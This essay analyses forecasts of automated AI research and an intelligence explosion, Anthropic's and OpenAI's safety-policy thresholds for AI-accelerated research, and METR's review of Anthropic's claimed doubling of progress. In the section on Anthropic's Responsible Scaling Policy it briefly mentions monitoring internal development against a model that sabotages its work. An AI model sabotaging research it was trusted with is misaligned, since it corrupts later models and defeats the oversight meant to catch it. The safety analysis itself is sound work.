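Clark's milestone looks easier to check, since AI either has or hasn't built a successor alone. But the AI would start with code, data and computers that people had supplied, so a forecaster would need a rule for how much of that counts as human involvement. A company might also never have AI build a model alone, because the model would be better with help from the company's researchers.

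### Choosing the experiments

Research includes a lot of programming, which an automated coder would do with little human labor. But someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the experiments need chips. A company with unlimited programmers and a fixed supply of computing power can test only so many ideas, so its progress depends heavily on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. According to thezvi, forecasters most often name taste as the main limit on automated research.

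The AI Futures Project's model includes two numbers for research taste. One is a top human researcher's advantage in taste over a median one, which the project's forecasters put at about fourfold. The other is how steeply AI's taste improves as models advance. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that Lifland had raised his estimate of this slope from 2.1 to 2.3, while Halstead used 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. With a steeper slope, the model forecasts a superhuman AI researcher sooner.

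Lifland made the change in response to a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, matched "expert humans" on research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, and taste matters most when nobody can quickly tell a good choice from a bad one. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, the agents did not stick with their best ideas.

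People also disagree about how much taste the job requires. Clark describes most AI research as "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as scaling models up, debugging and adjusting settings, and he thinks models already do this well. He accepts that no AI has come up with a new paradigm comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, replies that the evidence shows models taking over a junior scientist's work, but not that they have taste, creativity or the ability to set a coherent long-term research agenda. Bradley also thinks that software engineering as a whole has a higher ceiling of skill and complexity than AI research in the narrow sense. If so, AI might automate AI research before it can do everything a programmer does, the reverse of the order most forecasters assume.

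Persistence might make up for some lack of research taste. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Patel expects the same mixture of "incredible persistence" and overlooked easy discoveries to work in AI research. One weakness of the comparison is that a failed training idea uses up chips that could have tested another one, while a failed proof takes only the model's own time.

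Because of this limit, research speeds up by much less than the researchers do. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives figures from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. If AI made them 1.3 times as fast, progress would speed up by 10% to 12%. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate and AI's help stayed the same, progress would speed up by 24%.

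Some economists argue that a shortage of computing power would cancel out most of the benefit of automated researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strong version of that view is now wrong, because METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI. He still thinks computing power could plausibly become the main limit a bit later. His reasoning depends on AI having caused the doubling. If Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, the doubling is weaker evidence of how much extra labour can achieve without it.

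### Clark's odds

In May 2026 Clark gave a 30% chance that an AI would be able to build its successor on its own by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028. If the first figure runs to the end of 2027, his estimates imply about a 43% chance that this happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened by then.

Much of his evidence comes from tests of separate research skills. On CORE-Bench, which requires an AI to reproduce a paper's results, the best score reached 95.5%, and one of its authors declared the benchmark solved. The top score on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 16.9% to 64.4%. Anthropic also tests how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the training four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 the average was 52 times.

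PostTrainBench, the test closest to Clark's milestone, gave a weaker result. It measures how well AI can do the last stage of a model's training, and the best systems scored about half as high as people. The four tests show that AI can do much of the work of building a successor, but not that it could decide what the successor should be, because they all set the problem in advance and score the answer automatically.

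### Everyone moves to 2027

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, about a year after his median for the automated coder. Lifland's median was around 2030. On November 10, both moved their medians to 2027, and everyone who wrote the November update thought it would probably arrive that year.

The main cause was METR's finding about Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. That speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had judged overall progress to be behind it. Of the three August forecasts, Kokotajlo's had the fastest progress, but it gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

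Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. As Greenblatt's model illustrates, if computing power for experiments does not change, researchers must become several times faster to produce that speed-up.

The update uses several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes or leaves out |
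|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty | Automation speeds up progress no further |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Employees may exaggerate, but growth may also be faster than exponential |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Automation speeds up progress no further |
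| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | The later date trusts employees' estimates; the earlier one assumes AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| The project's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |

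The last method gives the earliest date, partly because it allows for further automation and partly because its simulations start with better AI taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later, because the simulations that met this requirement were speeding up less quickly.

The result is fragile. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations reached such a speed-up by November, so the filter selects cases to which the model gave a very low probability. This works well if the model was basically right and the world happened to follow one of its faster paths. If the model was wrong about how research works, the simulations that pass the filter may be wrong about the next step too. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and they called the analysis highly preliminary.

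The six rows also share much of their evidence. Anthropic's employees estimated the uplift, Anthropic's models rated its automation levels, and the filter uses a speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. Agreement between the methods is therefore little protection against errors in data from Anthropic.

The forecasters' most important input is METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, so readers can't check it. The forecasters present their inference as conditional on METR being right.

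### If nobody slows down

The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is a strong condition because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2027 ends without a SAR and companies have paused some of their training, the forecasters can say that progress would have been fast enough without the pauses. They have a legitimate reason for the condition, because Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause, and a forecast of what will happen without a pause shows more clearly what pausing would prevent. But someone should decide before 2027 ends how large a slowdown counts as substantial.

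### From AI research to all white-collar work

The next milestone in the project's forecasts is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and therefore able to automate all white-collar work. The November update puts the chance that it will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%, again assuming no slowdown.

These odds imply that a SAR would quickly lead to a TED-AI. If the chance of a SAR in 2027 is 70% and no TED-AI arrives without one, a 35% chance of TED-AI before 2028 means that it follows a SAR within months half the time. A 65% chance means that it does so more than nine times in ten. In August, Halstead had set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown steps that AI cannot do in parallel.

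Tadepalli's main objection concerns this step. He points out that people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect it to stall before it can do everything else. To learn law, management or biology, for example, it might need data that nobody can produce quickly, however good the AI is at research. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about other fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

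The project had been trying to avoid the term "AGI", but in its August charts Lifland and colleagues used it as the label for TED-AI. The definition of TED-AI resembles the one for which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, except that those experts had to imagine an AI better than the 90th-percentile professional and TED-AI has to beat the best. Lifland's group gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving within 14 months, while the Institute's experts expect their easier milestone to take more than 20 years. The no-slowdown condition may explain a little of the gap, but the definitions can't, so the two groups must disagree about how fast AI will develop.

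### Those who expect it later

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of the project's reasoning but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks the forecasters were correcting an earlier mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid progress for months. In his thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

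Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and published an explanation of them. He changed his mind partly because of what the reported productivity gains would imply. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain in speed would mean that Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up its leading models. He doubts that its researchers would agree. He estimates from OpenAI's survey, which asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents, that the agents make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

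His conversion probably understates how useful AI is. By his description, the survey compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. He expects the true figure to be slightly higher than 1.3.

Tadepalli has a better argument about computing power. If AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment they design is worth more, so a sensible company will give them more chips for experiments. He thinks it would be strange if Anthropic had not done this. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments, and Tadepalli expects faster growth in the power used for experiments to explain about as much of the speed-up as AI's help does. If he is right, the 1.7-fold figure behind the November forecasts is too high.

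Google DeepMind's recovery also makes him doubt that AI assistance determines which company leads. Its newest Gemini models had caught up on public benchmarks by November, even though its research automation figures look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He concedes that there is probably still a gap between the companies' unreleased models.

Others object on grounds of cost. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each step was more expensive than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. Naam says that they attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and leave open how much came from AI. If each step keeps getting more expensive, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher but lack the money and chips to make good use of it.

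A forecaster can expect a later date without being pessimistic about benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AI timelines are several decades long. He and Lifland disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about whether high scores mean that AI is close to doing the whole job. A run of record scores should therefore change Lifland's forecast much more than Erdil's. OpenAI has begun to publish how often AI completes research tasks unaided, which would be better evidence for settling their dispute.

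Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The community is small, so counting its members' forecasts overstates how many are independent.

People who expected fast progress have recently forecast better, but the record also suggests how much to discount a company's promises. Todd found that AI company leaders' six-month predictions would have held up well if read as six to 18 months. OpenAI's March 2028 target was 29 months away when Altman announced it in October 2025, so allowing up to three times as long gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. The later end may be too cautious, because the rule comes from much shorter predictions and OpenAI declared its research intern on schedule.

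## Safety-policy thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasters who moved their dates to 2027 did so mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies already required them to strengthen their safeguards if AI sped up research by a certain amount. If a company misjudges whether it has reached such a threshold, the result can be worse than a wrong forecast, because the company may keep building more capable models without the protections it promised.

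### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two conditions for this threshold, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

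The doubling dates from October 2024, when a model could cross Anthropic's threshold in either of two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or it could dramatically accelerate the growth of "effective compute", a measure that counts a better algorithm as if it were more chips. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth in one would be about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. In March 2025, according to AI for Less Suffering's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separated its thresholds for AI research into two.

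By July 2026 Anthropic's threshold still required a doubling, but of the rate of progress in "capabilities" instead of effective compute. It used the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, which is harder to double than an average because it is at least as high. Outsiders can estimate capabilities more easily than effective compute, since test scores are often public and the details of training are not, but capabilities have no natural unit.

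The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed more. Under the older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model past a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that pledge for cases in which Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had never been as binding as many readers thought, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

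The rest is mostly a list of protections. As Rodriguez describes it, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time it reaches the threshold, and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. Both address the danger that the threshold is supposed to signal. If AI is doing much of the research, a thief who steals a model also gains its ability to do research, and a model that sabotages its work could affect later models.

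### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI's equivalent is the "AI self-improvement" category of its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Models at that level require stronger security controls.

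OpenAI rates a model Critical when it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs would show this. The early sign is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is a generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, taking one-fifth as long as it did in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

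Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up in AI progress, and OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold is a fivefold one, so a company could be well past the first and far from the second. OpenAI's High threshold does not depend on the pace of progress. A company could reach it by giving every researcher the equivalent of an excellent assistant and still see little acceleration if its experiments were held up by a shortage of chips.

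OpenAI's survey of its research staff suggests that the company was close to High by November 2026 or had passed it, if one trusts what people say they would trade. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's people to keep its coding agents. If each assistant were worth as much as a researcher, a team of ten would do the work of 20 and should be willing to lose half its members to keep them. A team willing to lose 40% values six people with agents as highly as ten without, which makes each agent worth about two-thirds of a colleague. But Tadepalli describes the survey as a comparison with GPT-5.2, while the framework's baseline is 2024, so the total gain should be larger.

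### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

The dispute about Anthropic's threshold began with the company's August 2026 risk report on its own models. Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two and that its models had not crossed the threshold. In September, it estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. On November 2, Anthropic warned in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

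METR published its findings three days later. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi, which quotes the report at length, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trained its models, staffing figures, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but the agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it.

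METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

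In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The broadcaster KSL quotes METR as saying that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL adds that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

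Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering where the company stood against its policy and its new safety and security steps.

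On November 6, Cotra compared the public report with the policy's two conditions and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10 it amended its stock-market filing to say that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's expectations about its research.

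The word "expect" in the policy allows this. The wording is useful because strong security takes a long time to build, and a company that waits for a measured doubling will start too late. But it also lets Anthropic meet the threshold by making a forecast, and outsiders cannot check what a company expects. If progress slowed next year, nobody could say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in November 2026 or had only predicted wrongly that it would.

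Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, says Anthropic now has to consider wider monitoring of what its models do, stronger infrastructure and more testing for weaknesses. Anthropic's founders told investors that safe development might require slowing the growth of capabilities, particularly when AI itself is speeding up that growth. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had so far said only that it was evaluating the implications.

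### AI's share of a doubling

METR's two main estimates, a doubling and an 80% share for AI, can combine in two ways. If causes add, a doubled pace is the old pace plus an equal extra amount, and AI supplies four-fifths of the extra:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

If causes multiply, AI speeds up research by one factor, everything else speeds it up by another, and the product is 2. An 80% share then means 80% of the logarithm:

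2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

That leaves a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else. The two methods give similar answers at this size. Starting from the 1.9 on Anthropic's index instead of the rounded 2, both give about 1.7, the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecasts.

The table repeats the calculation across the range of estimates. The last column uses a 50% share, which roughly matches Tadepalli's expectation that extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of the speed-up as AI does.

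| Overall speed-up | Where the figure comes from | AI alone, 80% share, adding | AI alone, 80% share, multiplying | AI alone, 50% share, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the index's interval | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate from the index | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.45 |
| 2 | METR's overall judgement | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.50 |
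| 2.8 | High end of the index's interval | 2.44 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.00 |

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends first on how one reads the policy. On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the overall speed-up would then have to reach 2.25 if the causes add, or about 2.4 if they multiply, and METR's central estimate is below both figures. On a looser reading, the overall pace must double and AI must plausibly be the reason. Cotra's summary of the second condition fits the looser reading better, and METR's view that AI causes most of the acceleration would satisfy that condition.

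The first condition is then the difficult one, because METR's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side on both readings. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", and that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was strictly accurate but misleading, because a reader could not have guessed that the private figure was only 1.5% below the threshold, a difference far too small for this kind of data to detect.

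The 80% figure is less well supported than the doubling, and METR calls it very uncertain. One of the few supporting arguments that Anthropic left unredacted is that the pace picked up in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR also believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this argument. The acceleration's persistence is better evidence. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR does not think any of them could have sustained it for a year. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people were finding promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas at a time and seeing which worked.

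AI's share was growing over the year, but the index averages the whole period, so AI's contribution in October 2026 could be larger than the average. METR did not rule out that the acceleration was itself increasing.

### Twice as fast as which year?

METR's ratio of 1.9 uses a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If some earlier period had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall to about 1.6.

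The threshold also depends on which earlier speed-ups the baseline includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers largely developed that method, so an ordinary research success can cause a burst of progress. Counting the years of reasoning models as the normal pace makes the threshold harder to cross.

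METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR says the figure may have fallen because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. The doubling would be less alarming if Anthropic was catching up, because a company can move quickly while it repeats what others have done, but slows once it draws level.

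The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different method. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually produces a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, the rest of the trend line is only 1.4 times as steep as before. Someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could even see a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it.

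Unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. The Indian Express lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Adding the newest results raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the case that Anthropic had let METR publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the published argument, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's conclusion.

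Even if the slope were measured perfectly, doubling the number of points gained in a year would mean doubling progress only if a point represented as much progress at the top of the index as lower down. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The index may also understate improvement. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

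### Twelvefold researchers, twofold progress

Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain in productivity with the company's best internal model, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's progress had only doubled over the year, though some gap between reported productivity gains and progress is normal.

Cotra calculates how large the threshold should be. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

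For the search for better algorithms, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays fixed, the labour needed rises with the square of the desired speed-up, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the pace keeps rising. Cotra estimates that after several months of accelerated progress, the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold. A tenfold gain here means that every researcher works ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers because large teams spend much of their time coordinating.

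Cotra finds her figure surprisingly close to the reported 12-fold gain, but warns that the true requirement could be much higher or lower. The agreement does not show that either number is right. Her figure is the labour that would be needed if AI had caused the doubling while experiment compute grew as usual, and whether AI caused it is the point in dispute. Someone who doubts that researchers are ten times as fast can use the same calculation to argue that something else must have contributed to the doubling. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who work seven times as fast speed up progress only 1.6-fold, which makes the requirement even harder to meet.

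If training compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve seven to nine times as fast to reach OpenAI's fivefold pace. Cotra's formula implies that this would take about 50 to 80 times as much labour, but nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range.

METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, because employees answered the Slack polls without much thought and a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Other measurements give different figures because each one measures something different.

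| Measurement | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Time that experienced open-source developers took with and without AI | 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39% longer) |
| METR's later trial, developers from the first trial | The same | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| METR's later trial, new developers | The same | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |
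| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | Workers' own estimates with and without AI | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
| Anthropic's code records, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per contributor per day, against 2021 to 2024 | 8 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | Employees' own estimates for the best internal model | About 12 times |

Trials are the most rigorous of these, but some developers are reluctant to work without AI, which distorts the results. In an update on its developer experiments, METR (2026) concludes that AI probably sped up open-source developers in late 2025, but it could not determine by how much. The trials also used public tools and outside developers, so they cannot show how much unreleased models help the people who train them.

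Surveys cover everyone, but respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and value, because it expected changes in speed to overstate changes in value. A worker with AI may write three reports in the time one used to take, although only the first was worth writing. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected that to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. These estimates rise steadily but are far below those in the Anthropic polls, and METR suspects that even they are too high.

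Counting code doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher and first author on the original time-horizon study, used several economic models to estimate what this implies about researchers' total output. All of them gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone.

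A simplified calculation shows how such an inference works and how sensitive it is to its assumptions. Suppose coding is one-third of a researcher's job, the rest of the work stays the same, and the two combine to produce output as labour and computing power do in Cotra's formula. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. If coding is only a quarter of the job, output grows 1.7-fold. If coding is one-third of the job but half of the new code is padding that a human would have left out, useful code grows fourfold and output grows 1.6-fold.

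Kwa assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, a gain of just over twofold is well short of the tenfold gain that Cotra thinks is needed to double progress. But his estimate is a lower bound for an earlier quarter, and it leaves out everything AI does for researchers besides writing code.

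Unlike the surveys, the capability index measures results. It therefore includes whatever AI contributed, but also the effects of new data, hiring, experiment compute and luck, and it does not show how much each contributed. A company has to combine the index with weaker evidence about how its researchers work to judge whether it has crossed a threshold defined by what caused the progress, as METR did to arrive at its 80%.

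In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer choices. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

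The same review criticized the argument for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. METR recommended that Anthropic report measurements that would give earlier warning. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from models it had not yet released.

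## From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 meant that AI was speeding up the company's research, or soon would be. Most arguments for danger also require this acceleration to feed on itself until years of progress take months. The mathematician I. J. Good thought this would happen automatically. He wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and reply that an explosion might not follow if new ideas become too hard to find or some other input runs short.

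### The chance of an explosion, given the milestone

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so it can separate a milestone from its consequences. An early example is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

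METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters a similar question about AI research. They asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, effective compute grew about 1.8-billion-fold over the six years, and matching that in two years would take growth of about 43,000-fold a year.

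| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% | Some were much more sceptical |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review backed by more than 30 countries. They say forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, but only the superforecasters' estimates did, while the experts' hardly changed. Both groups thought the chance of a threefold acceleration in time was only about one in five, even if AI beat researchers on month-long projects.

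The experts' answers are odd if the milestone is a necessary step toward an intelligence explosion. If a threefold acceleration requires the milestone, a forecaster who gives the acceleration a 20% chance overall and a 20.5% chance after the milestone must be about 98% sure that the milestone will arrive. A forecaster who is less sure must think the acceleration could happen without it. The same reasoning implies that the superforecasters give the milestone at most a 44% chance. These inferences are rough because each median may come from a different person.

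The deadline also lowered the forecasters' estimates. The two-year period had to start by January 2027, and the study assumed that AI would reach the milestone by 2027. If AI reached it at the end of that year, after a year of normal progress, 2028 would have to bring five years' worth. So a forecaster who expected an explosion in 2030 could still answer "unlikely".

The groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to the world. The superforecasters' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year, was below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but the superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention. The medians are fragile because there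 were 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive.

### When the loop pays for itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They imagine a company where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the company doubles the efficiency of its software, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the company has already made the easiest improvements, so the next doubling takes more work. If the additional AI researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, the next doubling comes sooner than the last.

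The model behind this has one equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

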